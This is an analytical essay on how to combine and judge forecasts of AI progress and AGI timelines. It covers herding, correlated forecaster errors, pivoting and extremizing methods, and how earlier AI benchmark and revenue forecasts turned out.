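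The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 30% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody does. Both might answer 30%, although the first sees no chance of unmistakably rapid progress. The second could also defend answering 0%, since that is the most likely share of votes.

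The critics also complained that the Institute had left out the words "best matching". A panellist who expects even less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose it, so a vote for "slow" doesn't mean the panellist expects everything in that scenario to happen. By early December the Institute had corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended this kind of question by saying it lets the Institute reward accuracy on subjects that have no objective measure.

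The panel's AGI question avoids the confusion about vote shares because it asks for the probability that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. But panellists still have to predict their colleagues' opinions. Suppose a panellist expects a system to meet the definition in 2032 but thinks most of the panel won't accept this until 2036. Her correct answer is 2036, and giving it isn't herding, because her colleagues' opinions are part of what she has to forecast. A reader who compares her answer with an ordinary forecast of 2032 would wrongly conclude that the two forecasters disagree by four years about when AGI will arrive.

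### Measuring herding in AI timelines

Herding or exaggeration in forecasts of AGI dates is hard to measure, mainly because the test devised by Bernhardt and colleagues needs known outcomes. Researchers could apply the test to short-range AI questions that have resolved, using the consensus at the time of each forecast. A rough calculation suggests that about 150 independent forecasts would be enough to detect exaggeration as strong as that of German analysts. Many forecasts of the same benchmark would count as far fewer independent ones.

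The Forecasting Research Institute could run an experiment like the one on Estimize without waiting for AGI. It could show the panel's latest median to a random half of its panellists before asking everyone for new AGI dates. If that half gave more similar answers than the other half, the Institute would know how strongly panellists influence one another. It still wouldn't know whether they had moved too far, since some might have been right to learn from the group.

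## Does the signal survive when forecasters share information?

When many forecasters revise in the same direction, they may have found separate reasons to change their minds, or they may all have read the same report. Separate reasons justify moving further than the forecasters' average, whereas a single shared reason justifies moving only as far as the average, however many people cite it. Many recent revisions to AI timelines rest on shared evidence, much of it from METR.

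### How many independent forecasters is a crowd worth?

Averaging cancels the errors that differ from person to person but leaves the error that everyone shares. Suppose each of *n* forecasters has the same error spread, *s*, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *k*. The average squared error of their mean is then

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*k*)

If the errors were independent, *k* would be zero and the result would be *s*²/*n*. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be just as accurate:

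*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*k*)

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number counts as more than 2, because the limit is 1/*k*. At that correlation, even the 1,580 respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey would be worth fewer than two independent researchers. (Nobody knows the real correlation.)

If each forecaster has an error spread of 8 years, the average of ten independent forecasters has a spread of 2.5 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the spread is 5.9 years, and adding a thousand similar people lowers it only to about 5.7. Adding just one equally accurate person to the original ten lowers it to 4.8 if her errors are unrelated to the group's and she gets about a third of the weight.

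### How quickly extra economists stop helping

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured this correlation among professional forecasters of US economic growth and inflation. They used data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters from late 1968 to mid-2023. For each group size, they drew 30,000 random groups and calculated how accurate the group averages were.

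| Forecast | Error correlation | Squared error of 5 forecasters, relative to 1 | Squared error of 15, relative to 1 | Most independent forecasters a crowd could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 0.80 | 84.1% | 81.5% | 1.25 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.83 | 86.5% | 84.2% | 1.20 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.58 | 66.4% | 60.8% | 1.72 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.63 | 70.4% | 65.5% | 1.59 |

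(The last column is one divided by the correlation.)

Five to ten forecasters provide nearly all the benefit of averaging. Adding an eleventh improves the average only 1.8% as much as adding the second did, however correlated the forecasters are.

Real forecasters differ in accuracy, and some pairs have more in common than others. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds on average across groups of a given size, with *k* now equal to the average covariance of two forecasters' errors (how much they vary together) divided by the average variance of one forecaster's errors. A particular group can do much better or worse than that average, so a reader who could identify the five best economists would have good reason to prefer them over a random five.

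Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if they used different evidence. An unforeseeable recession, for example, makes every growth forecast too high. This probably explains some of the high correlation for growth, which the surveyed economists could hardly predict at all three quarters ahead. No method of combining forecasts can remove this kind of error, but a reader can adjust for the part of the correlation that comes from counting the same evidence many times.

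Shared errors also make the spread of forecasts a poor guide to their accuracy. If ten forecasts of AGI have a spread of 3 years, the usual formula for independent measurements gives their mean a margin of error of about one year. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002) warn against this calculation because forecasters are drawn towards the previous period's average and so aren't independent. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), which analysed more than ten thousand forecasting contests from the same US survey, rejects the assumption that individual forecasts scatter symmetrically around the truth. The true date could therefore easily fall outside the range of all ten forecasts.

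### Nine new signals or one?

Suppose the published evidence about AGI, taken together, points to 2040. Nine forecasters know this evidence, and each also has one private signal, such as a conversation with a researcher or an unpublished experimental result. Each private signal is as precise as all the published evidence combined, and the nine signals average 2030.

Each forecaster sensibly gives half the weight to the published evidence, which points to 2040, and half to her own signal, so the nine forecasts average 2035. But there are ten equally precise pieces of evidence, and nine of them, the forecasters' own signals, average 2030. The best estimate is therefore (2040 + 9 × 2030)/10, or 2031. The average of the forecasts gives the published evidence half the weight when it should get a tenth.

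Now suppose that all nine saw the same new signal, which pointed to 2030. Each still says 2035, but there are only two pieces of evidence, so 2035 is already the best estimate, and the other eight forecasts add no information to the first.

The next table includes two cases in between, and assumes that each piece of evidence has an error spread of 8 years.

| Different new signals among the nine forecasters | Average forecast | Best estimate | Error spread of the best estimate |
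|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2035 | 2035 | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 2035 | 2033.3 | 4.6 years |
| 3 | 2035 | 2032.5 | 4.0 years |
| 9 | 2035 | 2031 | 2.5 years |

Going beyond the average is consistent with the result Diebold and colleagues use, that equal weights are best when all errors have the same spread and correlation. That result applies to combining the nine forecasts with one another, while the date of 2031 also uses the old estimate of 2040. That date amounts to giving the new average a weight of 1.8 and the old estimate a weight of −0.8, which would be a slope of 1.8 in the regression used for company earnings.

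How much the forecasts differ can help indicate whether the forecasters relied on private signals or a shared one. Nine private signals would typically produce a spread of about 4 years, while one shared signal would put every forecast at exactly 2035. A tight cluster is therefore a reason not to go beyond the average. Scattered forecasts are harder to interpret because carelessness also produces scatter.

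Forecasters may also have already moved too far from the consensus. If 19% of their distance from it was excess, as Chen and Jiang found for stock analysts, the average forecast would be about 2033.8 instead of 2035, which leaves less to correct. If forecasters gave their private signals 90% of the weight instead of half, the average would already be 2031.

### Asking forecasters to predict one another

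A reader usually sees only the forecasts and can't tell how much of the evidence behind them was shared. Palley and Soll (2019) proposed a method they call pivoting, which also asks each person to predict the average of the others' answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes how these predictions can reveal shared information.

In the example with nine private signals, a forecaster whose own estimate is 2035 expects other people's signals to average 2035 too, since that is her best guess at the truth. She also knows they will combine their signals with the published evidence for 2040, so she predicts they will say 2037.5. Across the group, the average prediction is 2037.5 and the average forecast is 2035.

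The simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the average forecast away from the average prediction by the gap between them. The gap is 2.5 years, so the estimate becomes 2032.5. An analyst who also knew that there were nine separate signals, and that the forecasters gave half the weight to their private signals, could calculate the full correction to 2031.

If all nine had read the same report and knew it, each would predict that the others would also say 2035. The gap would be zero, and the method would correctly leave the average unchanged. But if each wrongly believed that only she had read it, each would predict that the others would say 2037.5, and pivoting would move the estimate to 2032.5 for no good reason. AI forecasters could easily make this mistake if several hear the same rumour from staff at an AI company and each thinks it is exclusive.

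*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) uses a version of the model in which only some people, called mavens, have private information. The others, called laypeople, know only the shared evidence, so they give the same number for their own forecast and for their prediction of the others' forecasts. The ideal correction depends on the proportion of mavens and on how much weight they give their private information. In the model, the forecasters know the proportion, but the person combining their forecasts doesn't. Minimal pivoting doesn't require estimating either quantity.

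In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, Palley and Satopää (2023) use the predictions to give each person a separate weight. They report that their method outperforms existing ones in simulations and experimental data, and that it tolerates noisy answers.

The gains so far look modest. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Palley and Soll found potential benefits in four studies, and several later methods brought mild improvements on general knowledge questions. A newer variant by Rilling (2024) beat three of the earlier methods in 8 of 12 datasets. Some people already know the answers to general knowledge questions, so success on those questions may not carry over to forecasting AI timelines.

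A great advantage of these methods for AGI is that they don't need a record of resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its panellists for both their own dates and their predictions of the panel's average in the same survey. It would have to ask before showing them any current results, and even then, panellists who remembered the last published median might repeat it as their prediction.

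### Pushing probabilities away from the middle

Extremizing applies the same idea to probabilities. Suppose the shared evidence gives an event a 50% chance, and each of nine forecasters has private evidence that raises her probability to 60%. Each forecaster's evidence moves her odds from 1:1 to 3:2, multiplying them by 1.5. If the nine forecasters' evidence is independent, the odds should be multiplied by 1.5 nine times, which gives about 38:1, or 97%. If they all saw the same evidence, the combined probability is still 60%.

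An analyst who extremizes chooses something in between, usually by raising the average odds to a power. A power of 1 leaves the forecast at 60%, a power of 2 gives 69%, and a power of 9 treats all the evidence as independent. The Good Judgment Project made this kind of correction, but it could use hundreds of resolved questions to learn how large the correction should be. A power that worked for its geopolitical questions could be far too high for AI questions if AI forecasters share more of their evidence.

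An adjustment for private evidence should move the forecast away from the probability based on shared evidence, rather than away from 50%. Suppose the shared evidence gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, and private evidence raises each forecaster's probability to 20%. Squaring the odds, which pushes the forecast away from 50%, gives 6%, even though every forecaster's private evidence pointed upwards. Starting from 10% and counting the private evidence twice, as two independent pieces, gives 36%.

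Extremizing may also help when nobody has private information. As Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues explain in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors tend to push very low probabilities up and very high ones down. A simple average of noisy probabilities is therefore often too close to 50%.

### Separating knowledge from noise

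To decide how far to go beyond the average, an analyst has to know why the forecasters disagree. Satopää and colleagues use a bias-information-noise model, in which an event happens if the sum of all the signals that bear on it is positive. A forecaster sees only some of those signals, mixed with irrelevant ones, and she can't always tell which are relevant.

- Bias is the average difference between the forecaster's total and the true total.
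- Information is the covariance between the two totals, or how much they vary together.
- Noise is the rest of the variation in the forecaster's total.

The researchers applied the model to yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project's tournament open for no more than 180 days. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of what different people knew. If forecasters disagree because they have different information, a simple average loses some of that information along with the noise.

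Estimating the full model requires forecasts and outcomes for many events, which rules it out for AGI dates. The study also tested a simpler method, the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator, that works on a single question. It uses the fact that information alone can explain only a limited amount of disagreement, so extreme disagreement must come partly from noise. But the method requires an estimate of the probability that the shared evidence supports. The tournament didn't routinely ask forecasters for this, so the study used 50%. On an AGI question, the consensus from just before the news would be a better starting point, provided everyone had been answering the same question.

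### How one surprise can look like a thousand errors

Shared information also affects the studies that test whether revisions predict outcomes. Earlier researchers had found that stock analysts' errors were predictable, which suggested that analysts were not using all the information they had. Keane and Runkle (1998) retested this in *Are Financial Analysts' Forecasts of Corporate Profits Rational?* with a method that allowed for correlated errors, and could not reject the hypothesis that analysts were rational.

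Suppose the price of oil rises unexpectedly, so that 50 analysts overestimate the profits of 20 airlines. A researcher who treats these as 1,000 independent errors will conclude that analysts are biased toward optimism, even though a single event caused all the errors. Keane and Runkle also allowed for discretionary write-offs, which lower a company's reported earnings but which analysts leave out of their forecasts. Some apparent errors therefore came from comparing a forecast with an outcome it was not meant to predict, much as a forecast of AGI under one definition can look wrong under another.

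Their earlier paper on price forecasts, *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, also reached a different result from previous studies when it tested professionals individually. *Predictability in Financial Analyst Forecast Errors* (2003) offers another reason why errors can look predictable in hindsight. While analysts are still learning how a company's earnings behave, their errors follow a pattern, even if they use every new result correctly.

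The same correction can change the result of a study of AI revisions. Suppose a researcher has 200 revisions, made by 40 people after each of five news events. Treating them as independent, the researcher finds a slope of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1. If the revisions after each event are similar and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each group of 40 is equivalent to about two independent revisions, or about ten in the whole dataset. The standard error rises to about 0.45, so the true slope could easily be zero. Researchers should therefore treat all the revisions that followed one event as a cluster.

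A study of whether one forecaster's revision predicts later changes in the consensus must also leave that forecaster out of the consensus. Suppose five forecasters all say 2040 and one of them moves to 2030. The mean of all five falls to 2038, so her revision seems to have predicted a change in the consensus, although nobody else moved. In a panel of 264 people, the same revision would move the mean by only two weeks, but many comparisons of AI forecasters include only a few well-known people.

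Researchers also have to separate the first people to revise from those who followed them. If one forecaster moves to 2032 because of new evidence, eight others copy her, and 2032 turns out to be right, one discovery would be counted as nine successful revisions. Identifying who moved first requires the exact date of each revision, which FutureSearch's comparison of repeat forecasters doesn't give.

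Forecasters who revise late aren't necessarily copying others. Good stock analysts tend to revise late, so a study that discarded all late revisions could lose the best ones. A fairer test would be whether each late revision improves on a forecast that already accounts for the earlier ones.

Finally, a study should separate a forecaster's own contribution from her response to news that everyone saw. Suppose ten people read METR's report on Anthropic and move their dates two years earlier on average, while one of them moves hers five years earlier. Her own contribution is the extra three years. If outcomes later support a two-year shift but not a five-year one, the report was informative but her judgement added nothing. A reader would still have been right to move an older consensus two years earlier.

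Taipliadis estimated a "rational consensus" for company revenues. Nobody has built a similar benchmark for AGI dates, but the average revision among people who read the same report is a rough substitute. This works only if the average includes readers who left their forecasts unchanged.

### Are the methods behind AI timelines independent?

Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They argue that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but add that all the methods have significant limitations.

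The three methods can go wrong in different ways. A survey's result can change with its wording, and a market price can move because few people are trading. A model that compares computers with the brain depends on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and such estimates differ by orders of magnitude. None of these faults would affect the other two methods, so the agreement among the three is good evidence that no single fault produced the whole shift.

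When forecasters share information, agreement among the three methods is much weaker evidence that three separate sets of facts point the same way. Survey respondents and market traders both read about new AI models, and Sarma and colleagues say that market estimates often shift to earlier dates soon after major releases. If the three methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, like those of growth forecasts, together they would provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent methods.

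METR's time-horizon data are an obvious common input, but they can't explain the whole shift because METR introduced the measure only in March 2025. The AI Impacts surveys had already shifted towards earlier dates by then. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 Biological Anchors model estimated a median around 2050, also updated towards earlier dates in 2022.

| Forecast | Does it rest on METR's time horizons? | Other common inputs |
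|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024 | No, they came too early | Experience with the same AI models |
| Cotra's model, 2020 and 2022 | No, it came too early | Trends in computing power and algorithms |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Unknown | Major model releases; other published forecasts |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Probably in part; the panel also forecast METR's measure | The panel's earlier results |
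| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Yes, heavily | Revenue from coding agents |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Yes, for one of three methods | AI company revenue; reports of how much AI speeds up programmers |

The AI Futures Project's August forecast shows how hard it is to find independent methods, even within one team. Its three methods gave similar dates, but the revenue method ties revenue to general AI capabilities, and all three feed into the same model of how those capabilities grow. Kokotajlo treated the result of a METR study of programmers as roughly the lowest plausible value for coding uplift. He also chose a longer doubling time than Anthropic's employee surveys implied, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. His forecast and Lifland's therefore share some judgements as well as data.

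A mistake in METR's trend would affect every forecast that relies on it. The simple extrapolation used earlier for an Automated Coder reaches a time horizon of one year of work in 42 months if the horizon doubles every four months, but in 73 months if doubling returns to the seven-month rate METR measured between 2019 and 2025. In that case, everyone who relied on the faster rate would be about two and a half years too early.

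Investment by AI companies is not fully independent evidence either. Sarma and colleagues warn that the firms spending the most are often those predicting AGI soonest, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. They are less careful when they cite an "independent" European assessment that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. By their own account, that assessment reviewed the same evidence as theirs, and RAND published both.

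A forecast based on different evidence would be a better check on the METR-based dates than another extrapolation of METR's chart. Naam's figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google are one possible source of such evidence, and they suggest slower progress. If they had shown the same acceleration as METR's tests, that agreement would have been a reason to predict an earlier date than the average of the METR-based forecasts.

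## What do AI forecasts that have already been resolved show?

People who forecast AI benchmark results just after a major advance have usually been more accurate than people who forecast just before it, although some overshot. Much of their advantage came from knowing the latest score rather than from better judgement. We can learn very little about AGI dates from this record, because people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late have predicted near-term progress about equally well.

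### Before and after o3

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced a new model, o3, partway through. The timing accidentally made the survey the closest thing to an experiment comparing old and new AI forecasts.

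The announcement affected forecasts most for FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The previous best score was 2%, and OpenAI reported 24% for o3. According to Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Epoch also reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

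| Respondents | Median forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | About 11% | About 30 points too low |
| After o3 | About 51% | About 10 points too high |
| Everyone | 40% | 0.7 points too low |

The newer forecasts were clearly more accurate than the older ones, but the median of all forecasts, including those from people who had not heard of o3, was more accurate still. This was partly luck, because the newer forecasts were too high and the older ones happened to offset the error. If the final score had been 51%, including the older forecasts would have made the result worse. In hindsight, the best weight on the newer median was about 0.75, since the outcome fell three quarters of the way from the older median of 11% to the newer median of 51%.

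Much of the newer group's advantage required no skill. The question asked for the best score by the end of the year, so once o3 had reached 24%, a lower forecast made no sense. Just raising the old median from 11% to 24% would have cut the miss from about 30 points to about 17, which is two thirds of the newer group's improvement.

Forecasters may also have overshot because OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so people who extrapolated from 24% started about five points too high.

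Different people answered at different times, so the comparison is between new and old forecasts, not between revised and unrevised ones. The January respondents may also have differed from the early December ones in ways unrelated to o3.

Later respondents also did better on the leaderboard for the whole survey. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the 413 ranked people answered before o3 and 275 after it. It also gives the ranks of three of the project's staff, both overall and within their own group, which allow a rough count of how many people from each group finished near the top. Eight of the top 41 had answered before o3 and 33 after it. That is 6% of the earlier respondents and 12% of the later ones, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in 20.

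However, Ajeya Cotra came third using older information. She had registered her forecasts on 13 December, about a week before the announcement. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she says she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### The other benchmarks

The survey covered four more benchmarks: RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is the score of a strong human solution), SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) and OSWorld (everyday computer tasks).

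| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

Binksmith and colleagues say that forecasts made after o3 were generally more bullish than earlier ones. If that was true of each benchmark, we can work out roughly how the two groups did, because the median of all the forecasts lies between the medians of the two groups.

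- On Cybench, the earlier respondents' median was at most 62%, so they missed by at least 20 points. The later respondents can't have missed by more than that.
- On OSWorld, the earlier respondents missed by at least 12.6 points. The later ones did better unless their median was above about 85%.
- On SWE-bench Verified, the later respondents' median was at least 88%, so they missed by at least 7 points. The earlier ones did better unless their median was below about 74%.
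- On RE-Bench, the overall median was so close to the outcome that either group could have won.

So newer forecasts probably helped on two of these benchmarks and may well have hurt on SWE-bench Verified. The news about SWE-bench Verified was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI had announced a score of 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because the model had five attempts at each problem and their question allowed one. The best score that counted in December was 62%. Some respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, but this argument was weaker with a starting score of 62% than with one of 72%.

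The survey also gave respondents an outdated figure for the best Cybench score, 35%, and no announcement corrected it. A US government institute had already measured 45% for an earlier OpenAI model, but Binksmith and colleagues did not know about that result when they wrote the question.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. But OpenAI had changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues expected at that point to leave the chemical and biological question unresolved. Without that question, the average score is 0.14, which is fairly good, so how accurate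 these forecasts look depends on whether one ambiguous question is counted.

### The revenue forecast and its old baseline

The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

Respondents had an outdated starting point here too. The survey gave them a total of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The $16 billion forecast was 3.4 times the total respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, so the old baseline explains around two fifths of the $14.4 billion miss.

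Epoch AI attributes less of the error to the baseline. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. By either calculation, most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. Cotra also underestimated growth from the same baseline, forecasting about $17 billion.

A forecast submitted in January 2025 could depend on a number from August 2024, but a recency-weighted average would have weighted it as entirely new.

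Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. About 80% of the 80% intervals they gave should have contained the outcome, but only 58% of those for revenue did. For the benchmarks, the share ranged from 70% to 87%.

These forecasters overestimated some outcomes and underestimated others. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The sample was also unusually bullish on AI to begin with, since AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their optimism made them roughly right about benchmarks and led them to overestimate public concern, but they still underestimated revenue.

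### An earlier surprise

In July 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, from 7% to 50%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts made around that time, including his own.

One set of resolved forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made predictions and then tried to persuade one another. In the first stage, around July, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, when Minerva was about to reach 50% with more than two years to go. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt points out that the experts may have heard about Minerva before they made their forecasts, in which case their advantage came from newer information rather than expertise.

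But newer forecasts were not always better. Steinhardt registered his forecasts on 17 July 2022, after Minerva, and compared them with the Metaculus forecast from the same day. Forecasters on another site, Hypermind, had until 14 August and could read his published reasoning. When the results came in the following June, Steinhardt ranked Hypermind last. Its forecast for MATH did well, but on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the outcome was far outside its predicted range. Steinhardt had warned publicly that Hypermind's median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was too low, because combining two existing models would already give about 74%, but Hypermind's forecasters apparently didn't use this information.

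One reader asked whether some of Hypermind's forecasts were old ones that nobody had updated. If so, the site's closing date made them look newer than they were.

Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. A year earlier he had thought they underestimated progress even more than ordinary forecasters did, but he was relying on informal conversations. When experts had to give numbers, with small rewards for accuracy, they did better. This is a reason to give more weight to a revision registered as a forecast than to one mentioned in an interview.

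Steinhardt's record also shows that forecasts can be less accurate over longer periods. The MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range he had predicted. At about the same time as he made that prediction, he gave a median of 80.7% for 2024, and the tournament's AI experts gave 80%. Barnett's Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), resolved at 94.8%. With much the same information, Steinhardt was nearly right one year ahead but about 14 points too low over the longer period.

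### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
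| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

When these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%.

The experts' advantage could reflect expertise or optimism about technology in general. The tournament's climate questions help separate the two. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while climate experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Climate experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were more accurate only in AI, where progress was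 fast.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile.

Even so, two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters. The median forecast may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it showed no advantage over extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

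A forecast of no change in AI benchmark scores in 2025 would have missed the SWE-bench Verified result by 26 points and the results on Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath by 39 to 48 points. Trend extrapolation is a stronger baseline. Anyone who credits an expert who revises a forecast with insight about AI should first check whether the new number is more accurate than extrapolating the published trend.

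### Forecasts that events quickly overtook

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Mythos result of 8 May, just over 3 hours, passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

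All of these forecasts were at most three weeks old on 8 May, so their age does not explain the error. The panel's medians are close to what METR's 2019 to 2025 trend would predict, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, the late-April figure of 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Kokotajlo and Lifland had recently revised their doubling times to 4 and 4.5 months, which would give between 5.5 and 6.4 hours. The May result favours their revision over the panel's consensus, although it is only one measurement of one model.

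An earlier wave of the panel had the same problem. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

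But the set contained only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the Institute's article noted. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a score of 14% corresponds to about two, so the forecast was off by about three problems. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. What AI could do therefore grew less than the top score did.

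Cotra did revise one of her forecasts for 2026. On 14 January, her median forecast was that the longest task AI could complete with 50% success by the end of the year would be 24 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March she had raised her forecast to over 100 hours, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Her colleagues at METR may never be able to tell whether she was right. Their estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, because they had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

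Cotra overestimated progress on benchmarks in her forecasts for 2025, but soon came to think her forecasts for 2026 were too cautious. A reader who lowered her 2026 forecasts because of the 2025 results would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded the predictions for 2025 in its *AI 2027* scenario by estimating, for each one, how fast progress was compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

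The components varied a great deal:

- The best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, not June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory that the authors had meant to publish, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one they did publish, which contained an error.

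The total depends on how these results are combined. They were averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would begin in late 2027, and at 84% it would begin around the middle of that year.

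One of the lower grades reflects a revised estimate more than an observed outcome. The scenario's figure for how much AI speeds up AI research looks too high mainly because its authors have since lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Such estimates still vary widely. For coding alone, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a range of 1.04 to 1.2 times from a METR study and an average of 4 times from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The scenario has a speedup of 1.9 times in AI software research by the end of 2026, and with estimates this far apart, people could grade that as either a hit or a miss.

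Its other markers for the end of 2026 are clearer. They are a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, and an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. METR's figure in May was more than five doublings short of that horizon.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians were already later than the scenario when they published it, so the 65% figure does not mean that their own forecasts were too early by the same amount. Their move to still later dates during 2025 fitted that year's evidence but soon looked doubtful. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, a period that began around when its forecast dates were furthest in the future.

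### How many surprises were there?

These projects contain dozens of resolved questions and hundreds of forecasters, but far fewer independent tests. When 421 people forecast the same FrontierMath score, one outcome tests all their forecasts. Scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey also tend to move together, perhaps because they all depend on the same general ability of the same models. If the forecast errors for each pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the five would count as about 1.7 independent tests.

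The projects also overlap. SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's revenue appear in both AI Digest's survey and the *AI 2027* grading, and Lifland worked on both projects. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's comparison and the tournament.

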